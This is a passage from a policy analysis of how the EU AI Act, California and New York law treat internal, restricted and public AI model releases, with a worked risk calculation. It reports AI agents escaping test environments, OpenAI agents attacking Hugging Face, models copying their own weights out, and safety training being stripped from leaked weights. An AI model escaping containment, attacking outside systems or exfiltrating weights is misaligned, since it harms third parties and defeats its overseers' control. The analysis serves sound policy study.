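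Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it. It might still have legal consequences in California, because the companies have made specific public promises about safety. The state is already suing OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law for allegedly misdescribing its tests. A company that claimed to have working controls when it didn't could face a similar suit, or a fine under SB 53 if the claim concerned catastrophic risk. Missing a deadline would be harder to punish, because SB 53 excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

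## The EU AI Act: market placement and the research exemptions

California and New York regulate some powerful models before anyone outside the company can use them. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, a developer's main duties for a general-purpose model begin when it places the model on the Union market, and two exemptions protect research. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations during tests, and lawyers began to argue about how far those exemptions extend.

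### What puts a model on the Union market

Market placement means much the same in the AI Act as in EU product liability law. A model is placed on the market when it is first supplied in the Union in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list examples such as offering a model through a programming interface, uploading it for download, or copying it onto a customer's own servers. Supplying a model to one vetted bank in Frankfurt is enough to count as placement. A developer based outside the EU has the same duties and must normally appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market.

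The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they don't bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ computing operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

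### What the provider then owes

The Act calls the company that places a model on the market the model's provider. Article 53 sets the provider's duties for all general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds more for models with systemic risk.

| Duty | Who receives or benefits from it | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation | The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on request | All, except free open-source models without systemic risk |
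| Explain the model's abilities and limits | Companies that build it into their own systems | Same |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Rights holders | All |
| Publish a summary of the training content | The public | All |
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it | The AI Office, which checks compliance | Systemic risk only |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | People in the EU | Systemic risk only |
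| Report serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Systemic risk only |
| Protect the model and its servers from theft and leaks | People in the EU | Systemic risk only |

The copyright policy must identify and respect the opt-outs that rights holders make under Article 4 of the copyright directive. Recital 106, in the Act's preamble, applies this requirement wherever the model was trained. A company that trained its model in California might have to show that it respected European opt-outs before it could supply a customer in Paris. The company could contest the requirement, because a preamble guides interpretation but doesn't create duties by itself.

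The EU AI Act requires the summary of a model's training data to be public even if only one company may use the model. California's AB 2013, by contrast, applies only to systems meant for members of the public.

Restricting access doesn't take a model out of the systemic risk category. The European Commission refuses to consider existing or planned safeguards as a reason to reclassify a model, because the provider still has to manage the risk. Vetting customers can count towards the risk reduction that Article 55 requires.

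The Commission also interprets "serious incident" broadly to include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out of the company. California requires a report of stolen weights only if someone dies or is injured.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

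### Duties before release

Some duties begin before a model is on sale. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic risk threshold. Companies plan their computing before they start training, so the notice may be due before training is complete. But the guidelines expect this notice from companies that train a model "with a view to placing" it on the market. A developer that never intended to sell its model could argue that it did not have to notify the Commission.

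The provider must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle. According to the guidelines, the lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which builds the model's general abilities. Everything the provider later develops from that run counts as the same model, even under a new name.

Following a voluntary Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Before they place the model on the market, they must send the AI Office a Model Report explaining how they assessed and reduced those risks.

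The report must also cover some internal use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, notes that companies must describe how they use the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how they plan to develop the model itself over the next six months. But the report is due only for a model that is going to market, so a company that uses its best model only internally may never have to report on it.

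A company that doesn't sign can comply in other ways, but it must explain how its measures meet the Act's requirements and may get more requests for information.

### When internal use counts as market placement

Recital 97 is the most important text on internal use. It exempts a company from the duties when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

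The European Commission's guidelines treat internal use as market placement if it is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union. In its answers to common questions, the Commission says internal use counts "at least" in these cases, which leaves room for others.

The exception in Recital 97 sets out when the duties do not apply, but it doesn't follow that they apply in every other case. A developer outside the exception could still argue that the duties apply only if it has supplied the model to someone.

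If the test is right, a model that screens job applicants in Dublin is on the market, because it affects their rights. One that only summarises staff meetings probably isn't. An unreleased model that writes code and training data for the next model the company will sell is harder to classify. The company might need the unreleased model to build the new product, but not to run it once it is finished. "Essential for providing" a product could refer to either building it or running it.

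### Article 2(6): models made for science

Article 2(6) exempts an AI model or system if its developer made it specifically for scientific research and development and it serves no other purpose. The exemption has no time limit and also covers the model's output.

To qualify for the scientific research exemption, a model must be both developed and used for science. A general-purpose model doesn't qualify just because its developer shares it only with biologists. Pistillo's example of a model that might qualify is one that Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute built to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies.

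The Act doesn't define scientific research, but recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. To separate the two, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes trials in a full-size factory. By analogy, an AI project's scale and purpose may help classify it. A small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception would meet both criteria for scientific research. A model built to make a company's chips run more efficiently would not meet the purpose criterion.

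Neither test is fully convincing. Scientific research can be enormous, as the Large Hadron Collider shows, and Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) accepts that the Commission might include AI research on that scale. Under EU data protection law, scientific research is a broad category that includes technological development and privately funded research. Purpose is also hard to judge in an AI company, where a discovery about how models learn may become part of the next product.

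OpenAI's biology model, GPT‑Rosalind, shows how narrow the exemption could be. OpenAI checks that customers are doing legitimate research, but those customers include drug companies. If a company uses the model to develop a medicine for sale, the work looks product-oriented, and scientific research is no longer the model's sole purpose.

### Article 2(8): work before release

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of any type of model or system from the Act before it reaches the market or enters service. Commercial work qualifies, so OpenAI can rely on this exemption while it prepares a product, but not once the product is on the market.

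The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions". A company that tested an unreleased hacking agent on a hospital's live network could not claim the exemption, but the same test on a simulated network would be exempt.

The Act is less clear about a model that its developer never intends to release. Because the model is never placed on the market, all work on it arguably takes place "before" placement, and the company could describe years of internal use as testing. Pistillo argues that Article 2(8) stops applying when the model is first deployed, even if only to the company's own staff.

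### Pistillo's case for covering internal use

Unlike SB 53, the AI Act does not expressly mention internal deployment, and Pistillo treats whether the Act covers it as an open question. The memorandum describes several ways the Act could cover it, mainly through the rules on AI *systems*. A system consists of a model and the other parts people need to use it, such as an interface and tools.

The most direct argument relies on the definition of putting a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". An American developer that gives an unreleased coding agent to its engineers in Dublin seems to meet that definition. The Dublin office may also be a "deployer", the Act's term for anyone who uses a system under their own authority. The Act also covers systems whose output people use in the Union, so it could apply to an agent that runs only in California if the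 developer sends the agent's research results to Dublin.

Pistillo also considers a broader meaning of market placement. Under the EU's deforestation law, a trader's use of goods in its own business counts as commercial activity. If the same were true under the AI Act, giving a system to employees in the Union could count as placing it on the market. Pistillo doubts this argument because it stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" and removes most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

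Bringing a system within the Act has little effect unless the system falls into a regulated category, such as high-risk systems. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply to models. This gives opponents their best argument, because the Act covers general-purpose models when a provider places them on the market but doesn't mention putting them into service.

Pistillo replies with another sentence from recital 97. If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market. Companies can do little with a bare model, so most valuable internal uses involve a system. Pistillo adds that excluding these models would be odd, because the Act would then cover in-house systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

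This reply implies that using a model in any in-house system places it on the market, which would leave recital 97's exception for purely internal processes with almost nothing to cover. Pistillo quotes that exception only in a footnote. The Commission's test fits the recital better, because it covers important internal uses and still leaves the exception some purpose. Pistillo's argument also depends on use "in the Union", so a company might fall outside its scope by keeping an unreleased system and its output away from European staff.

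### Models that escape from a test

In its first regulatory move under its new powers, the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. MLex (2026) reported this on 7 September, after OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face and a similar disclosure by Anthropic. On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

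That report came from Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A Commission official told the outlet that the AI Office would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

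Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act could not leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

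To enforce Article 55, the Commission has to establish two points. The first is that Article 2(8) doesn't exempt the tests. It could argue that the agents ended up in real-world conditions, and the exemption doesn't cover testing in those conditions. But the Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data and check that it meets the rules. That definition describes a planned trial, whereas OpenAI meant to keep its test contained, and attacking Hugging Face was not the agents' intended purpose.

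Even if the Commission won that argument, it would still have to show that the model was on the market, and a model that escapes has not been supplied to anyone. The official's phrase about affecting the EU market resembles the Act's definition of systemic risk, which determines how heavily the Act regulates a model, rather than its definition of market placement, which determines whether the duties apply.

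The Commission told MLex that internal use, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing, might count as market placement, and that it would assess each incident separately. The Commission could argue that the attack affected the rights of people in the EU whose data the agents reached. But if every such accident made a test count as market placement, a developer would not know whether it had to comply until something had gone wrong. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said a case-by-case approach was "not enough for legal certainty".

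A stronger argument relies on models the companies already sell. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks from development as well as use. If a test model came from the same pre-training run as a product on the EU market, the European Commission would treat them as one model and could ask whether the provider had assessed the risk of an escape. The Commission acknowledges that it may need non-public details of training to tell whether two releases are the same model, so the companies' replies could decide this point.

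The connection is easier to make for Anthropic. In September it disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. One was Mythos 5, which shares its weights with the public Fable 5. If the Mythos 5 test took place after Fable 5's release in the EU, Article 2(8) would be a weak defence. If it took place earlier, Anthropic could argue that the Act does not apply to pre-release testing, regardless of the guidelines on a model's lifecycle.

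Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026) relays in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which resembles the stronger theory. As of 6 December the Commission had not announced an investigation, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies.

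Scannell also told MLex that the AI Office can do little more than impose fines, because it cannot keep a model off the European market. The guidelines contradict him, since they list a recall among the measures the Commission can request. But a recall would have no effect on a research model that OpenAI had never supplied to anyone.

According to Euronews, the Commission compares the escapes to a virus getting out of a laboratory. But the AI Act has no counterpart to the duties a laboratory owes simply for holding a dangerous virus.

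### Mythos and customers outside the Union

European officials had to wait for access to Mythos. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen to request access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. In June, Anthropic agreed in principle to give ENISA access, and the agency was testing Mythos 5 by September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI released GPT‑6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access within about a week.

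The Commission hasn't said whether political pressure produced the agreement with Anthropic. Neither side has said which version of Mythos 5 ENISA received, which matters because a version with stronger safeguards could give a misleading picture of what the model can do.

Article 92 gives the AI Office the power to evaluate models, but only those the Act covers. The Office could have evaluated Mythos Preview in April only if a model offered to a few chosen companies, most of them American, counts as being on the Union market.

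Suppose one of those companies is a bank in New York. If it uses the model only in New York, to check its own software, the developer has not supplied the model on the Union market. If the bank's staff in Frankfurt also use the model with the developer's permission, the developer probably has supplied it on that market.

If the bank builds the model into an AI system and offers that system in Paris, then under the guidelines the model counts as being on the Union market too. The model's provider is then the developer, unless the developer has excluded use and distribution in the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way". In that case, the bank becomes the provider and would have to document and summarise the training of a model it did not train.

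The repaired software that a Glasswing partner sells in Europe contains no model, so the guidelines' rule about building a model into a system doesn't apply. The repairs might count as output used in the Union, but the Act's provision on such output covers AI systems, not the general-purpose models inside them.

A developer can therefore probably keep a restricted model outside these duties if its contracts exclude the Union and its customers comply. The AI Office would then have to ask for access, as ENISA did, because it would have no right to examine a model that could find weaknesses in software used by European hospitals.

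Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June. Once Fable 5 was available in the Union, the Commission could treat Mythos 5 as the same model, because the two share their weights. Article 92 would then allow the Commission to evaluate Mythos 5 even if no European company had access to it.

### Market placement at each tier

| Access tier | Is the model on the Union market? | What could change the answer |
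|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Usually not | Use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the Union |
| Research-only release | Only if the supply is commercial | Article 2(6), if the developer made the model solely for science |
| Restricted release | Yes, if a customer may use it in the Union | A clear exclusion of the Union |
| Staged release | Yes, from the first commercial supply in the Union | Keeping the early stages outside the Union |
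| Public hosted release | Yes, if Europeans can use it | Blocking access from the Union |
| Open-weight release | Yes, if the release is commercial, even if it is free | A purely non-commercial release |

The Act has no equivalent of SB 53's exception for outside evaluators. A developer that gives an unreleased model to ten testers in Berlin would have to rely on Article 2(8), or argue that it supplied the model for testing and not for use on the market.

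Limiting a download to researchers can increase a developer's paperwork. The open-source exemption requires a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model, and under the guidelines a research-only licence doesn't qualify. If the supply is commercial, a developer that restricts its weights to researchers must therefore prepare the technical documentation, which it wouldn't have to do if it released them to everyone under such a licence. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

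A model released in stages is placed on the market only once, but the provider's duties continue. Under the guidelines, providers are expected to assess risks more thoroughly before key decisions in a model's lifecycle, and expanding access from 50 companies to the public would almost certainly be such a decision. Under SB 53, the same step might not require a new report.

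## Whether restricted access should lighten safety duties

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that supplies a general-purpose model to one bank in Frankfurt has most of the duties it would have if it sold the model to everyone. Lawmakers could instead make safety duties (to prevent harm and keep the weights secure) heavier as more people gain access.

The first argument for lighter duties is that restricting access gives a developer more control over how its model is used. A developer with a few dozen customers has fewer potential misusers, and it can find out who its customers are, watch what they do, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Lighter duties would also reward developers for being cautious and let researchers study a model without the burdens of a product launch. However, most of these arguments concern harm done by users, and a model can also cause harm after it is stolen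 or while it is being tested.

### Fewer users and better vetting

If one user in a million would misuse a model, giving it to a thousandth as many people should prevent about 99.9% of the misuse. Vetting users should prevent more, because it discourages people who don't want to give their names. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept a version of this argument in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The framework allows a hosted model to have more dangerous abilities than an open-weight one. Once weights are public, a professional team can remove the safeguards and repost the model for people who lack the skill to do it themselves. A developer can prevent this by keeping the weights private and screening its customers.

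Vetting usually covers an organisation rather than the individuals inside it, who can still misuse the model. A bank's security engineer is probably less likely than an anonymous subscriber to have criminal plans, but far better able to turn a software flaw into an attack. Unlike the subscriber, the engineer also has an employer who can supervise and dismiss them. Restricting access may therefore lower the share of users who do harm but raise the harm each one can do. There is little evidence on the size of either effect.

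Customers with restricted access may also get a version with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic's partners do with Mythos 5. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from Apollo Research, raises the same concern about internal use, where staff may work with a less protected version that also has privileged access to the company's systems. Defenders and testers often need a model that doesn't refuse their requests. A law could allow this without lightening the developer's duty if the developer added other protection, such as closer monitoring or limits on what the model can connect to.

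### Monitoring and the Mythos Preview breach

A developer that hosts its model can notice a suspicious pattern of requests, suspend the account and improve its filters. If it has only 50 customers, it can also investigate each warning properly. A law can reasonably let such a developer take a risk that would be unacceptable if the developer could not reverse the release.

Anthropic's controls on Mythos Preview failed on the day it announced the model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat began using the model that day, 7 April. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was hosted, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's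 source backed up the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

The group was still using the model two weeks later, when Bloomberg published its report. A state security bulletin, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), records that the group got in through a vendor's systems and that Anthropic had since revoked the access.

Withdrawing access worked because the group never had the weights. Monitoring seems to have worked less well, since the group used the model regularly for two weeks. The group reportedly avoided cybersecurity tasks, so classifiers for dangerous requests may have had nothing to flag. A developer that relies on vetting would also need to check that the person using each account is the one it vetted.

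David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model. The breach makes that more plausible but isn't evidence of it, since the group included someone with inside access.

### Leaked weights and the senators' letter to Meta

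Anthropic could cut the group off, but Meta lost control of LLaMA's weights. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. Within about a week, someone had posted them on the forum 4chan as a BitTorrent download.

That June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who later introduced the federal bill on AI risk evaluation, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, because it had put so few protections on the release. They also complained that LLaMA would write a message pretending to be someone's son in need of money, a request that ChatGPT refused. The letter had no legal force, but a court deciding whether a developer was negligent would also ask whether a leak was foreseeable. After LLaMA, a developer that sends out copies of its model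 would have difficulty arguing that a leak was unforeseeable.

Each additional recipient adds to the risk. If every recipient independently has a probability *p* of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients does so is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose each recipient of a model independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 recipients and about 63% with 1,000. Giving copies only to researchers could therefore require stronger security than a public hosted release, in which users don't receive copies.

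Safeguards offer little protection after a leak. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B using less than $200 of computing. Other researchers removed such protections from a closed model through the developer's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a hosted model further. A developer could detect and stop misuse of its fine-tuning service, but it couldn't do anything about a stolen copy. It therefore makes sense to base the duty to secure the weights on what the model can do without safeguards, regardless of who its customers are.

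### Distillation as a limit on restriction

Restriction also loses value as other developers catch up, whether through their own research or by distilling a stronger model. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. One US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

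The advisory partly supports restricted access, because a developer with 50 known customers is more likely to notice one that is collecting answers in bulk. But if the developer also sells a public version of the same model, rivals can collect answers from that version instead. Its filters may keep the most dangerous answers out of their training data, but models trained on the remaining answers still gain general skill at reasoning and coding, which is also useful for hacking. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that rules aimed at a single developer don't apply to the actors who spread its model's abilities without permission.

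A restriction may therefore give defenders months to repair their software, and a lighter duty based on it should probably expire or come up for review. A developer could argue instead that its duties should shrink as rivals publish comparable models, because its own release then adds less danger. Tse and colleagues apply this idea of marginal risk to testing, and would require the most intensive tests for an open-weight model that exceeds the best closed models and only simplified tests for one well below them. The argument works for misuse, since an attacker who can download a similar model gains little from the developer's. But a developer's agents are no less likely to escape from a test when a competitor has similar agents, so the argument doesn't extend to accidents.

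### A worked sum

The following figures are invented, and their only purpose is to show how the answer depends on where the harm comes from. Suppose a hosted model has *N* users in a year, a share *m* of them misuse it, and each misuser causes harm *H*. Suppose also that there is a probability *t* that someone steals the weights and a probability *c* that the developer loses control of the model internally, and that either event would cost the public *L*. The expected harm *E* is then

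$$E = N \times m \times H + (t+c) \times L$$

If one in a million of ten million public users causes $5 million of harm, the expected harm is $50 million. A 1% chance of a theft that costs $2 billion adds $20 million, and a 0.5% chance of an equally costly loss of control adds $10 million, for a total of $80 million.

Now suppose the developer restricts the model to 10,000 users, 99.9% fewer than before. Expected harm from misuse falls to $50,000, but the $30 million from theft and loss of control remains, as it would if the developer had no outside users. Total expected harm falls by about 62%.

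| Who gets the model | Misuse by users | Theft | Loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million public users | $50 million | $20 million | $10 million | $80 million |
| 10,000 restricted users, same version | $0.05 million | $20 million | $10 million | $30.05 million |
| 10,000 restricted users, safeguards off, 100 times as many successful misusers | $5 million | $20 million | $10 million | $35 million |
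| The same, and each misuser does 10 times the damage | $50 million | $20 million | $10 million | $80 million |
| Developer's staff only | None counted | $20 million | $10 million | $30 million |

For the restricted release to be as dangerous as the public one, as in the fourth row, the expected harm from each user has to rise a thousandfold. A modest relaxation of the safeguards would therefore not cancel the benefit of restricting access. The result depends more on the model's overall ability. If the developer restricts a model because it is more powerful, and its theft or escape would cost $6 billion, the expected cost of those two risks alone is $90 million. That makes the restricted model more dangerous than the weaker public one, even without counting misuse by its users.

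The calculation also shows which duties restriction could lighten. A filter that halved misuse would be worth $25 million a year in the public release but only $25,000 in the restricted release of the same version. A security measure that halved the chance of theft would be worth $10 million in both. Under Judge Hand's formula for negligence, a developer that restricts access could skip an expensive filter but would still have to buy the security.

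Restricting access removes a larger share of the expected harm if theft and loss of control are very unlikely. If both probabilities were a tenth as large, the same cut in users would remove about 94% of it. Nobody can measure these probabilities well, but the events of 2026 make a very low probability of loss of control hard to defend. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among the companies whose models escaped internal testing environments over the summer. None of those escapes caused anything like $2 billion of harm, so they are better evidence of how often control fails than of how much harm a failure would do.

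Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend. For the kinds of misalignment it covers, Anthropic judges catastrophic harm less likely from outside use than from use inside the company.

### Rewarding caution

If a developer owes the same duties regardless of who can access its model, it gives up revenue by restricting access and gets no legal benefit. American export law can even penalise a developer for restricting access, because publishing the model's weights takes them outside the licensing rules. A developer that isn't sure how dangerous its model is should have a reason to start with 50 customers instead of 50 million.

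But lighter duties would also apply to developers that restrict access for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power. The lightest would apply to a company that shared its model with nobody and used it to get ahead of its competitors. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had built two successors to Mythos 5 and was using the stronger one heavily in-house, to write software and automate engineering. That month it raised its rating for one category of risk, which includes models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low". Under a law that lightened duties for internal use, Anthropic would have had the lightest duties just as its own estimate of the risk rose.

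Lawmakers can count restricted access as one way of meeting a safety duty, which rewards caution without exempting the developer. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, listing structured access and staged release with independent audits and adversarial testing as measures that reduce risk. The developer gets credit for the misuse its restriction prevents but still has to deal with theft and accidents. The AI Act already lets a provider count customer vetting in a similar way.

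### Room for research

Outside researchers find flaws that a developer has missed. Some need the weights to study how a model works internally, and others need a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, so they can measure what it can do. A university that had to meet the same safety duties as a company with millions of customers might give up the work, and the public would learn less about the model.

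The objection to lighter duties is that testing can be dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of what they could do with reduced safeguards. Regulators in other fields don't treat small-scale research as harmless either. Drug companies face tighter reporting deadlines during trials than after approval, and laboratories must register dangerous pathogens even if they only study them.

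Much research, however, uses models that could do little damage if they escaped, or involves no agents at all. A researcher looking for bias in a small model's answers creates almost none of the risk created by a team testing AI agents that hack autonomously. Lighter duties are therefore easiest to justify for research on less capable models. For the most capable models, a law could drop requirements that protect ordinary customers, such as filters on dangerous answers, but keep the requirements to isolate the test and secure the weights.

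### Four ways to write the duty

Suppose a developer builds a model that is very good at hacking. Its staff use the model first, then 50 vetted partners do, and finally the public gets a version with added filters. The developer's duties at each step depend on how lawmakers write them.

| What sets the duty | Staff only | 50 partners | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Very little | Light duties | Full duties |
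| Capability | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |
| Both | Weight security and containment | The same, plus checks on partners | The same, plus safeguards for anonymous users |
| A review at each widening | A review, if the law counts the first internal use | A new review | A new review |

**A duty based on access** is the easiest to apply, because a regulator can count customers more reliably than it can measure danger. It also costs small projects little. But the developer would owe least when nobody outside the company can see what the model is doing, and the duty doesn't account for the $30 million in the worked sum. Developers would also be tempted to stay just below any fixed number of users.

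A duty based on capability covers theft and loss of control at every tier. MAIAM, which two researchers at the SAFE AI Foundation published in September 2026, is a strict version. It places each system in one of three tiers (learning, exploration and frontier work) based on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its use and safety record. The highest score on any of these decides the tier. A developer can't put a powerful model in a lower tier by declaring that it is for education, because "purpose cannot lower the tier that capability demands."

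MAIAM also reverses the usual argument about restricted access by starting from the premise that a more dangerous model should have fewer users and stricter conditions. A developer that restricts such a model is therefore doing what the rules require and has no claim to lighter safety duties. Until a developer has shown that its model is safe, the model may go into the next higher tier.

The weakness of any duty based on capability is that capability is hard to measure. Regulators often use training compute as a substitute, but compute becomes a worse guide to ability as training becomes more efficient. Direct tests of dangerous abilities are better but cost more, and someone has to judge the results. MAIAM recommends an independent body to do this, because developers can't credibly grade themselves and legislatures are slow.

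**A duty based on both capability and access** can match each precaution to the risk it addresses. Developers' own policies already set capability thresholds and then deal separately with securing the model's weights and limiting what users can do, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A law could likewise base the required level of security on capability alone, and the required level of filtering on both capability and who the users are.

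Tse and colleagues combine capability and access differently, by considering together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do if modified, and how well society could cope with the harm. A given ability therefore counts as dangerous sooner in an open-weight model than in a hosted one. They sort models into a green zone for full open-weight release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone where the developer suspends release.

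The zones are useful for deciding about release, but they depend on what the authors call "holistic judgment", which would be hard to enforce. To fine a developer, a regulator would have to show that its judgment was unreasonable, not just that it had crossed a line. The framework also leaves out how open release might affect loss of control, because the authors found no substantial evidence that it makes this risk worse. That is reasonable for a framework about open weights, but it means lawmakers couldn't apply the framework unchanged to internal models.

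A new review each time access widens would address a possible gap in the laws of California and New York, which don't clearly require a new report when a developer opens a model to the public. Tse and colleagues propose that developers repeat the relevant tests whenever the release mode changes, and after material changes to the training data, the model's design or its ability to use tools. They cite Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then more users got access, and Z.ai published the weights only after it had completed its safety evaluations. Z.ai helped write the framework, so this is a company's description of its own good practice.

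*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that a developer should take the last step, publishing a model's weights, only if it has credible evidence that it can manage the risks, because the decision is permanent. The paper also warns against treating the lack of a catastrophe so far as proof of safety.

For hosted models, a reviewer could ask for what Americans for Responsible Innovation calls a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It sets out the evidence, assumptions and remaining doubts. A safety case for giving 50 banks access to a model might assume that each bank supervises its staff. That assumption would not hold for a public release, so the developer would have to write a new safety case.

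Requiring a review each time a developer widens access has two weaknesses. A developer could add customers in steps too small to trigger a review, which lawmakers could prevent by counting all the customers added since the last one. Reviews triggered only by new users would also miss the problem Kwon and Casper raised, that a model can become more dangerous while its audience stays the same. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* proposes a trigger that would catch this problem. Whenever developers internally deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model, they would have to argue why it is safe.

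A law based on both capability and access, with a review whenever either changes, fits the risks better than the other designs. It would also be the most expensive to run and would need a regulator that understands the models.

### Amodei's plan for internal models

In June 2026 Anthropic was still asking mainly for rules on release. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for giving the government legal authority to block or deter the deployment of a dangerous model, with penalties tied to the developer's global revenue. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules that would apply to a model long before its release.

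Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on models that help to build their successors, and limits on the pace of progress at the frontier. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, developers would have to assess the risks whenever they started developing a new model or tried to deploy one internally. Auditors would simulate attacks to test how well each company protects its weights. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that internal models are covered because they can go wrong or be stolen as easily as released ones.

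Under the speed limit, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. This duty depends on what the developer does with the model, so it would apply regardless of the number of outside users. The government could also stop a training run if a model reached certain capability thresholds without safety and security measures to match. Parekh calls this "something close to a license to train" and considers it the most far-reaching idea in the essay. Amodei also considered limits on computing power, but he prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer.

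Anthropic has adopted a weaker form of some of these rules. It delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and it limited its employees' use of another model while it improved monitoring. But Johnson reports that the company will try waiting two weeks before using new models to train their successors, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. Competition may explain the difference, since a company that waits alone falls behind, while a legal requirement would delay its American rivals too.

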